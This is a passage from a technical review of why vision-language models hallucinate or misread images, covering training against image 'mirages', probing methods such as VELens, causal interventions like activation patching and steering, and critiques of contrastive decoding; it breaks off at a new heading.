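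If models produce mirages because training never shows them a missing or wrong image, adding such examples to training should help. Ahmed and colleagues developed a two-stage method called TIDE. The first stage trains the translation network between the encoder and the language model to match questions with their own images. The second stage presents each question four times, with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model must answer when the image is correct and decline in the other three cases.

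They applied the method to ten VLMs, some of them more than once with different random seeds, and tested them on 1,000 new questions. The models gave mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The automated judge overcounted mirages compared with human labels, so all these rates are probably too high.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over four training runs fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. A chest X-ray of the wrong patient still looks like a chest X-ray, so the model must notice details to reject it. The training also made the model decline more valid images, up from 2.6% to 14.8%. Another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44.3% of valid images in one run.

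Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the second stage alone, tested which examples matter:

| Training examples | Mirages on blank and wrong images | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions to refuse | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

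The model needed examples in which the image itself was the problem, because practice at refusing was not enough. This supports the claim that ordinary training leaves a gap. The rise in the mirage rate to 96.4% seems to show that ordinary training also makes mirages more common, but the short answers in the training data may be responsible, since just instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%.

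The experiments give less support to the rest of the theory. Ahmed and colleagues mathematically analysed a contrast between right and wrong images, but mirages stayed near their original level when they trained a model with it. TIDE's first stage uses a different contrast and, without a filter to reject bad inputs, increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. None of the experiments tests whether the model imputes an image, since teaching it to decline would work equally well if it had been answering directly from the question.

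Learning to decline also did not improve how the model reads images it does receive. On HallusionBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error. Mirages and errors on altered pictures may therefore need different remedies, even if learned expectations contribute to both.

### Filling in an image or using cues in the question

A model could answer a visual question without the image in two ways. It could form something like an image internally and answer from that, which is completion in the full sense. Or it could go straight from the wording to a likely answer. For example, if the correct options in a benchmark tend to be longer than the wrong ones, a model could score well by choosing the longest option, without supplying any visual content. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "spurious images"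 and the second "textual biases". It offers the distinction as a hypothesis, based largely on measurements of internal activity.

Test scores cannot distinguish feature extraction from learned filling-in. Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with no image encoder on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, so cues in the text were enough for a top score. Its explanations were in some cases indistinguishable from the reference ones, so describing an X-ray does not prove that a model formed anything like an image of one.

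A model that imputes missing images is hard to distinguish from one that uses only the text. If the imputed images have the same distribution as the images that actually accompany a question, averaging over them in the imputation formula gives exactly p(a | q), the probability of each answer given the question alone. Both models would then give the same answers with the same frequencies.

Changing the wording can help because it removes cues in the text without changing which image is missing. Ben-Levi and colleagues reworded questions while keeping their meaning, and for some questions the response switched between a mirage and an admission that the image was missing. Phrasing alone can therefore determine whether a model proceeds as if it had an image. If researchers also rewrote the answer options, accuracy due to quirks of wording should fall, while accuracy due to an imputed image should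 largely remain.

Another approach uses questions whose usual answer differs from what most pictures show. Most photographs of bananas probably show yellow ones, but people may be more likely to ask about a banana's colour when it is green or brown. With the image removed, a model that fills in a typical photograph should answer "yellow", while a model that relies on the usual answers to such questions should answer "green" or "brown" more often.

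## Probes that test whether the information is in the features

When researchers can record a VLM's internal activity as well as its answers, they can use a probe to check whether the features contain the information that an answer needed. To find out whether an encoder distinguishes colours, for example, they run it on a few thousand labelled pictures with its weights frozen and save the vector of features h that it computes for each one. They then train a *linear probe*, which works like the final step of a classifier:

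$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left(w_y^{\top}h + b_y\right).$$

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b for each possible answer y, and the researchers then test the probe on new pictures.

Researchers can learn about the encoder from a probe's success only if the probe is simple. A large network could learn to recognise colours from almost any record of the pixels, but a weighted sum of the features works only if the features already separate the colours. If such a probe identifies red from the features and the model answers "green", the encoder distinguished the two colours and the error arose later in the model.

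This inference holds only if the probe reads the property it is meant to read. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read properties such as the colour of node A from single patches of a diagram. In pilot runs, probes on some patches were almost perfectly accurate because they detected whatever colour the patch contained, regardless of whether it belonged to node A. This shortcut disappeared when the researchers added diagrams with no node A, for which the correct output was "absent".

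### How VELens looks for unused evidence

Veikherman and colleagues used probes to estimate what share of VLM errors are utilisation errors, which they call *visual-utilization failures*. In the rest, which they call *visual-representation failures*, the visual tokens lack the necessary evidence. They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 images from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a collection in which annotators marked objects and listed their properties. Each question asked for the colour, material or shape of a named object and gave 11 colours, 15 materials or five shapes as options.

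VELens (Visual Evidence Lens) is a probe that builds on the *logit lens*. The last step of a language model turns a vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to vectors from earlier layers, which shows roughly which words each vector supports. VELens does this for the visual tokens that cover the object. If the object is a red traffic light, a token's score is the share of competing colour words that rank below "red". If eight of ten other colours rank below "red", the score is 0.8.

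VELens averages these scores over the object's tokens to get one number per layer. A logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, combines the numbers from all layers. The researchers trained it on properties that annotators had marked as present or absent. Because its input is one number per layer rather than thousands of activations, it worked well with only a few dozen examples of each kind.

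A second probe checks whether the tokens represent the object itself. Attention, which measures how strongly the object's name in the question draws on each visual token, worked better for this than ranks. VELens counts the evidence as present only if it finds both the object and the property. The best combination of probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. VELens found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

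### Allowing for the probe's mistakes

Those percentages are not yet the share of utilisation errors, because the probe also makes mistakes. Suppose that a probe finds the evidence in 70 of 100 errors. When the evidence is there, it detects it 90% of the time, and when it is not, it reports it falsely 20% of the time. If μ is the true share of errors with the evidence present, the probe should report it in a share of 0.90μ + 0.20(1 − μ). Setting this equal to 0.70 gives

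$$\mu = \frac{0.70-0.20}{0.90-0.20} \approx 0.71.$$

If the probe finds evidence in a share p of the errors, and has a detection rate s and a false-report rate f, the true share is μ = (p − f)/(s − f).

The difficulty is that nobody knows s or f for real errors, since nobody knows which of them have the evidence in their features. Veikherman and colleagues substitute two quantities that they can measure. They add noise to the object and record how often the probe still finds the evidence, here written f₋. They also blur everything except the object and record how often it finds the evidence then, written s₊. They assume that f is no higher than f₋ and that s is no lower than s₊. In this notation, their bounds are

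$$\frac{p-f_-}{1-f_-}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{p}{s_+}.$$

The lower bound comes from the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing, 1 − p. These errors include all the evidence-free errors that the probe correctly rejects, so 1 − p is at least (1 − μ)(1 − f), and therefore at least (1 − μ)(1 − f₋). Rearranging gives the lower bound, which is the simple correction with perfect detection. The upper bound is the simple correction with no false reports. For the probe in the example, the lower bound would be 62.5% and the upper bound about 78%.

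| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in which the probe finds the evidence (p) | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Published lower bound on utilisation errors | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| False-report rate that this bound implies (f₋) | 31% | 23% |
| Lower bound if the false-report rate were 50% | 69% | 40% |

The last two rows, calculated from the formula, show that LLaVA's result can hold even with a much worse probe, but the claim that most of Qwen's errors are utilisation errors depends on the assumption about f. The upper bound adds little. For LLaVA, emphasising the object raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which would put the bound at about 97%.

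The lower bound also depends on how much noise the researchers add. Without noise, f₋ equals p and the bound is zero. With the strongest noise they tried, LLaVA's f₋ fell to 10.4%, which would raise the bound to about 83%. Veikherman and colleagues chose a moderate level that left the object's property visible, so the correct answer stayed the same, but this doesn't guarantee that f is below f₋. In a clean photograph, for example, a table's legs and outline might raise "wood" in the ranking even if the features contain nothing about its material. Noise hides these cues too, so the noisy pictures could understate the false reports. They could also overstate them, because a model that follows such cues will mostly be wrong about objects whose cues are misleading.

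Some answers counted as errors may also not be errors. To simplify the annotations, the researchers labeled octagonal and diamond-shaped objects "triangular". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong, while a probe trained on the same labels can partly learn this odd category and so seem to show that the features contained evidence for "triangular".

When the researchers made the model's text tokens attend more to the object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found the evidence and 12% of the others. This supports the general diagnosis and shows that VELens separates errors that differ, although most of the errors with evidence remained uncorrected.

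### Charts, diagrams and 3D objects

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) traced errors in chart reading to the handoff from the encoder to the language model. They asked three models 3,968 questions about simple scatter plots, such as the coordinates of the red square or the distance between two points. LLaMA-3.2 11B answered 55% correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 55.7% and InternVL3 14B 69.3%. For every layer, they trained 16 linear probes, one for each combination of shape and colour, to read that object's coordinates. They tested the probes on pairs of x and y values that had not occurred together in training, so a probe could not succeed by memorising positions.

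The probes read every position correctly from the vision encoders of all three models. Inside the language model, their accuracy dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision and did not recover. For LLaMA-3.2 it rose gradually but stayed below the encoder's level, and for InternVL3 it stayed fairly high. The models' answers roughly matched the probe results. When Tartaglini and colleagues asked for the coordinates of all the points in crowded plots, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision got about 20% right and InternVL3 got nearly all of them. Supplying the correct coordinates as text substantially improved the first two models' answers to the basic questions. But it lowered the accuracy of all three on questions about overall patterns, such as correlations in plots of up to 128 points, so passing positions from the encoder to the language model is not their only weakness.

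Yoshida and colleagues found that probes could read some information about diagrams only after it had passed from the vision encoder to the language model. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on drawings of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. The model named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time but got its direction right only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Probes on single patches in the vision encoder could read the properties of nodes but stayed near chance for the properties of arrows. An arrow's direction became readable inside the language model, at the words in the question that name the two nodes. The language model apparently had the information by then but still answered almost at random. For paths of several arrows, probe accuracy was only slightly above chance. This is weak evidence because, with so many layers and positions tested, some probes could do that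 well by luck.

These two results are compatible. A point occupies one small region, so the patches that cover it can encode its position. The direction of an arrow from A to B depends on two nodes and an arrowhead, which usually lie in different patches, so a probe that reads one patch at a time is likely to miss it. The models also differ. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes were about as accurate just after the translation network as just before it, so this model does not have the loss found in LLaVA-OneVision.

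The gap between probe and model is even wider for counting blocks in 3D objects. Given two views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, Qwen3.5-27B reported the right number of blocks in every colour for 3.0% of the objects, while human volunteers did so for 93.3%. A probe on the features entering the language model recovered the exact counts for 65.0%. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 such objects raised the model's score to 68.6%, which confirms that the frozen encoder supplied enough information. The improvement also shows that comparing a probe with a model can be unfair, because the probe was trained on the exact task and the model may not have been. Even after fine-tuning, the model did not apply its counts consistently. It identified the most common colours correctly for 35.0% of the objects when answering from the pictures, but for 74.2% when given its own counts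 as text.

### Errors of seeing and errors of knowing

Many questions about pictures also require outside knowledge, such as which country a photographed landmark is in. Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that their split is unclear for such questions, because a wrong answer may come from missing knowledge. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted these failures by behaviour in four VLMs: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They counted a subject as recognised if the model accepted its correct name and rejected three wrong ones. If the model recognised the subject but answered the question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. If it then answered correctly, it had known the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. If it failed again, they classed the fact as unknown.

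On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the ranges across the four models were:

| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Subject not recognised | 9.2% to 22.7% |
| Subject recognised, fact unknown | 36.8% to 37.7% |
| Fact known, but not retrieved from the picture | 14.4% to 21.0% |

Missing knowledge was the most common failure. The last row, the closest match to a utilisation error, accounts for a minority of failures. This seems to contradict the VELens results, but missing facts could not have caused many errors there, because a question about the colour of a car needs hardly any outside knowledge. The shares also depend on how the questions were selected. Vo and colleagues removed every question that any model had answered correctly with a blank white image, which probably discarded many facts that are easy to guess.

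Unlike VELens, their probes are meant to predict which of these failures will happen before the model answers. Activity at the last image position predicted recognition with a score of 86.7, against 74.5 for a random predictor. Telling unknown facts from unretrieved ones was much harder, with a best score of 53.5 against 49.8. The highest score, 97.0, was for telling subjects that a model had never recognised from subjects that it stopped recognising when the researchers degraded the picture. However, only the second group contained degraded pictures, so the probe may have detected the damage. Vo and colleagues warn against treating their categories as established causes.

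### A blur that the encoder registers and the answer does not

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* uses probes to detect a change in the image rather than to predict an answer. Its author blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. The author then took 83 questions where the blur had hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities and trained linear probes on the vision encoders of six VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. The paper subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71.

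That subtraction makes the gap look larger than it is. A probe with no information would still be right half the time by guessing, which would leave a gap of about 0.4 to 0.5. The choice of questions also accounts for part of the result, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B, because the author selected questions that produced a small response in that model.

Changing an image often should not change the model's answer. A blurred red car is still red, so a model that keeps answering "red" may have used the image correctly. A probe that detects the blur shows that the features encode the blur, but not that they support a different answer. A better test would repaint the car blue and train the probe to read its colour. The model should then change its answer. If it still answered "red" while the probe correctly read blue, that would point to a utilisation error.

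### Information that a probe can read and the model ignores

A probe that extracts the right answer from the features does not show that the model uses that information. Suppose an encoder outputs one accurate measure of redness and one poor one, and the language model uses only the poor one. A probe trained on both will learn to rely on the accurate measure and outperform the model. The model's error still counts as a utilisation error, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model had recognised the colour and then lost it. Tartaglini and colleagues warn that their own probes may also rely on features that the model does not use or uses for something else.

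VELens also has the advantage of annotations that mark which visual tokens belong to the traffic light. The model has to find the traffic light itself, in photographs that contain more than 17 objects on average. If it looks at the wrong object, the error can therefore appear as a failure to use evidence it had. That description is accurate, but fixing the error would require better search rather than better reading of colours.

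To show that a model uses the information in its features, researchers have to change that information and check whether the model's answer changes too. Yoshida and colleagues overwrote the patches where their probes had succeeded, which lowered the model's accuracy on questions about nodes. The model was already close to guessing on the direction of arrows, so the test could not show whether it used that information.

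### Failed probes and the choice of readout

A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. Many probes first reduce the encoder's patch vectors to a single vector for the whole image, often by averaging. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested how much information this loses. They kept a SigLIP encoder frozen and changed only the *readout*, the step that combines the patches. They compared a *foveated* readout, which learns to give a few patches most of the weight, with SigLIP's own summary vector and a plain average. The name refers to the eye's fovea, which samples a small part of the scene. An "oracle" readout used the target's known position to average only the patches that contained it.

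In the main task, the probe had to name the colour and shape of one small object among 10 to 50 others, some of which shared its colour or its shape. The researchers then swapped the target's colour or shape with that of another object, so the number of each colour and shape in the picture stayed the same. They gave credit only if the probe was right about both versions. A second task used only black shapes. A third used photographs with pairs of questions about two objects of the same kind, such as the colours of an upper and a lower animal, and the question guided the foveated readout.

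| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |
| SigLIP's summary vector | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Foveated | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Oracle | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |

The foveated result shows that the patches contained information about which colour went with which shape. A researcher who looked only at the averaged vector would have concluded that the encoder did not capture this information. Michalkiewicz and colleagues point out that noisy labels and objects with several colours may partly explain why scores on photographs were modest, even for the oracle.

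Averaging fails because it dilutes small changes. If an edit changes M of the N patches by an average of Δ, the mean of all patches changes by

$$\frac{M}{N}\,\Delta.$$

SigLIP divides the image into 729 patches, and the target was about as wide as one patch, so it could touch at most four of them. Changing the target moves the average by only about 0.5% of the change in those patches. The swap may cancel some of this shift, because the other object changes in the opposite way. Every distractor in the scene also shifts the average. When the researchers increased the number of distractors with the target's shape from one to three, the accuracy of the averaged readout on single pictures rose by 28.4 points. The probe had apparently relied on the number of shapes across the whole scene. The foveated readout hardly responded to such changes.

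A linear probe can also miss information that is in a single vector. Suppose two features take the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when an arrow points forward, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it points backward. The features determine the direction, but no linear probe can recover it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The constant would have to be positive for the result to be positive in both forward cases, and negative for the result to be negative in both backward cases. A small nonlinear network could recover the direction by multiplying the two features.

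In the diagram study, probes on single patches of the encoder did little better than chance at reading the colours of arrows, yet Qwen3-VL-8B named those colours correctly 80.6% of the time. The picture reaches the language model only through the encoder, so the colours must have been in the encoder's output, either spread over several patches or in a form that a linear probe could not read. The weak encoder results for arrow direction are therefore poor evidence of an extraction error. A more powerful probe would give a fairer test, but if it were too powerful, it could learn to solve the task itself, and its success would no longer show what the encoder had extracted.

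### Why unused evidence does not yet implicate a prior

A utilisation error does not show where the wrong answer came from. In one example from Veikherman and colleagues, LLaVA or Qwen answered "wood" for an object made of glass, although VELens found the evidence for glass. A prior that such objects are wooden may have overridden that evidence, or the model may have read the material of a nearby wooden object or misread the right tokens. None of the probes described here can distinguish these causes, because they test only for the right answer and not for the source of the wrong one.

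*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* argues that the models do not rely uniformly on a fixed prior, since they respond to blurring on other questions. A prior could still dominate, but only on questions where it is strong. The models tended to ignore the blur on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models. Shared expectations could produce that pattern, but so could questions that can still be answered from a blurred image.

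A first test would compare each wrong answer with the model's answer to the same question without the picture. If a learned prior causes the errors where a probe finds the evidence, these two answers should match more often than chance. Some will match by chance because answers such as "brown" are common, and a researcher can estimate how many by shuffling the wrong answers among questions of the same type. If the wrong answers instead match the properties of neighbouring objects, the model probably used the wrong part of the image. Vo and colleagues collected answers to blank images, but used them to remove questions rather than to explain errors.

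Matching answers would still be only a correlation, so the stronger test is to change the prior and keep the visual evidence the same. Suppose a model labels metal tables as wooden, although a probe decodes "metal" from its visual tokens. A researcher could freeze the encoder and the translation network, then train the language model further on text in which tables are nearly always made of glass. The visual tokens entering the language model would be identical, so a probe there would give the same result. If the model now labeled the metal tables as glass, its prior must have supplied the wrong answer. If it still labeled them as wooden, the researcher would have to look for a fault in how the model finds or reads the evidence.

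## Interventions that remove, replace or add parts of a model

In an intervention, researchers change one part of the model's activity, let the later layers run as usual and compare the new output with the old one. If nothing else differs between the two runs, the change in activity must have caused the change in output, which a probe alone can't show.

In *ablation*, researchers set chosen units to zero, or to their average activity, and check what the model can no longer do. *Activation patching* needs two inputs, such as pictures of a yellow banana and a blue one. Researchers run the model on the yellow banana and save the units' activity, then run it on the blue banana but overwrite some units with the saved values. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", those units carried information that helps the model choose between the two answers. In *steering*, researchers take the average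 difference in activity between two sets of inputs and add it to the activity for a new input.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measure the effect of a patch with a restoration score:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

Here Δ is the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for two answers. The source is the run that supplies the activity, and the target is the run that receives it. Suppose the logit for "yellow" minus the logit for "blue" is +6 for the yellow banana and −4 for the blue one. If a patch raises the blue banana's gap to +1, R is 5/10, or 0.5, and the answer becomes "yellow". This kind of patch tests whether some units are enough to produce an answer, while ablation tests whether they are necessary for it.

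### Illusion-sensitive channels in denoising models

Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, used these methods on diffusion models, mainly a U-Net trained on photographs of churches. They gave it 35 colour illusions, each with two physically identical regions in different surroundings, and matched controls that showed the objects on a plain white background.

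They added noise to each image, ran the model on it once and subtracted the activity at one region from the activity at the other. They then divided the average of these differences by their standard deviation. Among the layers they had chosen in advance, the largest result was 0.66, at the U-Net's bottleneck, where the internal picture is smallest. The difference between the regions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the illusions as for the controls.

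The 0.66 comes from taking the most active channel (one of the layer's feature maps) at each position. Three other ways of combining the channels gave 0.36 to 0.39. The choice matters because Ranka and Chopra use 0.5 as the threshold for a medium effect, which all their denoisers passed and no classifier did. They conclude that learning to denoise matters more than the network's design. But when both received clean images, the church model and the classifier ResNet-50 had nearly the same peaks, 0.47 and 0.44.

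The evidence for a match with human perception comes from other images and layers. Ranka and Chopra compared the U-Net's activity with FLODOG, a model of human brightness perception built from oriented filters. The rank correlation reached 0.78 for simultaneous contrast and 0.70 for the Hermann grid, in which people see grey spots where white lines cross. Both values come from the best-matching layers in the decoder half, not from the bottleneck. On the 35 colour illusions, the average correlation was about zero. FLODOG handles only luminance, so the near-zero average is not evidence against an illusion, but the high correlations on other images do not validate the bottleneck channels.

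The researchers zeroed 140 of the 512 channels in one bottleneck layer, choosing ones that responded differently to the two regions. This reduced the difference between the regions in the next layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% when they zeroed 140 random channels. When they chose the channels without using the test image, the median reduction was 21.8%, and the difference fell for 32 of the 35 images. The selected channels therefore help produce the difference in the next layer.

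It is less clear what the signal represents. A unit at the bottleneck responds to a large part of the picture, so it could be accurately recording that one region has a dark background and the other a light one, with no error about either region's own colour. The white-background controls remove both the unequal surroundings and the illusion, so they can't show which of the two the signal represents. A better control would use surroundings that differ just as much but don't affect how people see the regions.

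### Why the injected activity moved no pixels

Ranka and Chopra then patched activity from each illusion into the denoising of its matched control. If the activity produced the illusion, one region of the output should have become lighter or darker than the other. In the main single-step test, this change was 0.004 times the pixel difference between the illusion image and the control, with a confidence interval that included zero. Three other models gave similar results. Ranka and Chopra use the term *perceptual phantom* for activity that affects the model's internal processing but does not appear in the picture.

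The researchers' control experiment undermines this conclusion. When they injected an artificial brightness change of two standard deviations into the same region, the output pixels didn't change either. The single-step test could not detect even a deliberate change in brightness, so its failure to detect an illusion means little. One likely reason is that the image had only light noise, so most of the output came straight from the input. They also ran a version with 20 denoising steps but report no such control for it.

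The injected activity was also unusual, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 to the activity it replaced, well below the 0.9 that Ranka and Chopra treat as normal. Later layers may have corrected it or been unaffected by it. To avoid this problem, the researchers zeroed or amplified the channels while the model processed the illusion image itself. Amplifying them up to threefold had no consistent effect on the regions' brightness. But zeroing them changed the picture by only 4.6% of its ordinary reconstruction error, and zeroing random channels had about as little effect, so the bottleneck had little influence on the pixels in this test.

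The two regions have the same colour in the illusion image by design, so any pixel difference between them comes mostly from background inside the measuring boxes. A fraction of 1 on this measure would mean that the patch had copied that difference, not that it had produced the brightness difference people see.

The results are still a reason to be cautious about inferring illusions from a model's output alone. The 17-layer denoiser that Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested returned almost the correct greys, but its internal activity could still have depended strongly on the surroundings. A later layer may cancel a distortion that an earlier one introduced. To show that this happens, researchers would need an injection method that visibly changes the output greys when they inject an ordinary brightness signal.

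### Conflicts between the picture and memory

VLMs suit interventions better because changes in their answers are easy to count. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured objects in photographs, for example making a strawberry blue. They then asked models what colour "this" strawberry is or what colour "most" strawberries are. Three models answered the first question correctly more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy on the second was 84–87% with ordinary pictures but only 38–47% with recoloured ones. In most of these errors, the picture displaces the remembered colour needed to answer the question, which is the reverse of a completion error.

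To build a steering vector, Golovanevsky and colleagues showed a model the same recoloured picture with both questions and averaged the difference in activity at the last token:

$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_i^{\text{this}} - h_i^{\text{most}}\big).$$

D is the number of pictures and h is the activity in one layer. Adding S over several middle-to-late layers pushed answers towards the picture, and adding −S pushed them towards memory.

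Lietzow and colleagues looked for the individual attention heads responsible in five models. They kept only pictures for which a model gave the object's visible colour when the question said "here" and its usual colour when the question said "usually". Patching between the two questions identified 2.5% to 4.8% of heads as important, mostly in the second half of the network. Some route information, and a few late ones write the answer more directly. The researchers then zeroed all the heads whose patches had promoted the source run's answer.

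| Intervention | Memory answers changed | Picture answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues: steering, colour | 90% to 94% | 46% to 57% |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues: steering, size | 67% to 86% | 28% to 52% |
| Lietzow and colleagues: removing heads, colour | 68% to 96% | 0.8% to 7.5% |

In both studies, researchers could shift a model from relying on memory to relying on the picture more easily than the reverse. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models use the picture by default and that a small set of heads must bring in memory. They found mostly the same heads when they repeated the search on stranger pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, although only 17 to 33 examples per model were usable.

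However, the heads may simply register which question is being asked, since changing "here" to "usually" changes the question. Removing them would then make the model answer the wrong question, but wouldn't show how much it relies on the picture versus memory when the question stays the same. The steering vectors have the same problem because they represent the difference between two questions. When Lietzow and colleagues varied the picture and kept the question fixed, removing the important heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the picture-based answers. The asymmetry remained, but it was much weaker in some models. They propose testing each question with each picture to separate the two effects.

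Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, kept the question the same. They showed models odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked them to complete a sentence such as "The wolf is howling at the". They found 20 attention heads that favoured the usual answer, "moon", and 20 that favoured the answer in the picture, "sun", mostly in the last layers. The "sun" heads gave about 60% of their attention to the picture, compared with under 30% for the "moon" heads.

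The researchers then weakened the attention of the picture-favouring heads to the image and strengthened the attention of the memory-favouring heads to the text. Memory-based answers rose from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from about 20% to 83% in Gemma3. The reverse change lowered them to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Making the same change to 100 random heads had little effect. Suppressing the picture-favouring heads did not change accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects a picture contains. These heads therefore seem to matter when the picture and memory disagree, and not for seeing in general.

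### When memory wins over a visible colour

A model makes a completion error in the strict sense when it registers that a banana is blue but calls it yellow. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied this error in ten models. Depending on the model, 4% to 42% of recoloured pictures led it to give the object's usual colour instead of the visible one. The models' internal activity distinguished the blue banana from a yellow one about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, which suggests that the encoder had extracted the colour correctly.

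For the causal test, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the activity of every token from the run on the ordinary yellow banana into the run on the blue one. This changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. Patching only the image tokens worked almost as well in most models, while patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers.

This shows that later layers still use the colour stored in the image tokens, but not why a model ignores that colour in the failures. Replacing the tokens of a blue banana with those of a yellow one is much like showing the model a yellow banana, so the model should answer "yellow" whether or not a prior influences it. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that no patch changed an answer from "yellow" to "blue". The flips also come from pictures the model had originally answered correctly. A test of the failures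 would leave the blue image tokens unchanged, remove the heads that Ortu and colleagues or Lietzow and colleagues link to memory, and check whether the answer becomes "blue".

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to correct failures with two kinds of steering. One added the average difference between recoloured and ordinary pictures to every token. The other used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen features linked to the visible colour and weaken those linked to the usual one. At their best settings, the two methods raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points across three models. The largest gain came from the sparse autoencoder, which corrected 14 of 293 answers and made three others wrong. The effect is small for an error that supposedly arises only after accurate encoding, though both methods may be crude. They could also make a model more likely to report unusual colours, so testing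 them on pictures of ordinary bananas would be a useful check.

### Contrastive decoding as subtraction of a prior

Contrastive decoding tries to remove the prior's influence without finding the heads that carry it. The model processes the question twice, once with the picture v and once with a damaged version v*. The method then combines the logits z for each possible next word:

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,z(v) - \alpha\,z(v^{*}).$$

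The variants differ mainly in how they produce the second set of logits. Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the image, while instruction contrastive decoding adds a disruptive phrase to the prompt (*CONCOR*, 2026). These methods assume that words favoured by the prior score about the same with or without a clear image, while words supported by the image score much lower when it is damaged (*MAD*, 2026).

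Suppose a model shown a blue banana gives "yellow" a logit of 3.0 and "blue" 2.5. With heavy noise on the picture, the logits fall to 2.8 and 0.5. With α = 1, the new logits are 6.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 for "yellow" and 5.0 − 0.5 = 4.5 for "blue", so the answer changes from "yellow" to "blue".

The calculation does not actually remove the prior. If the ordinary logit is the sum of evidence L and prior P, and the damaged picture leaves only P, then

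$$(1+\alpha)(L+P) - \alpha P = (1+\alpha)L + P.$$

Contrastive decoding gives more weight to the evidence and leaves the prior's weight unchanged. This helps when the evidence is right, but if the encoder has falsely detected an object, the method strengthens that false evidence too. It should therefore correct some completion errors and make extraction errors worse.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) reported gains of around four to five percentage points on several yes-or-no tests of whether an object was present. But a higher score could also come from a general shift in how often the model answers "yes", or a change in how it picks words.

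Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the subtraction acts specifically on false answers. They measured how far each method pushed a model's "yes" answers towards "no". A selective method would push false answers further towards "no" than true ones. On a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect separation, visual contrastive decoding scored 0.523 and instruction contrastive decoding scored 0.639. A third method, which keeps only the least useful visual tokens for the second run, scored 0.691, but on average it pushed false answers further towards "yes".

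The gains in captioning came mostly from a separate rule, used alongside the subtraction, that excludes any word much less probable than the model's first choice. This rule brings the output close to what the model would write if it always chose the most probable word. When Bendre and colleagues kept the rule but replaced the subtraction with random noise of similar size, the captions scored as well or better. A higher score with the subtraction is therefore weak evidence that a prior caused the original errors.

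### Replacing the encoder

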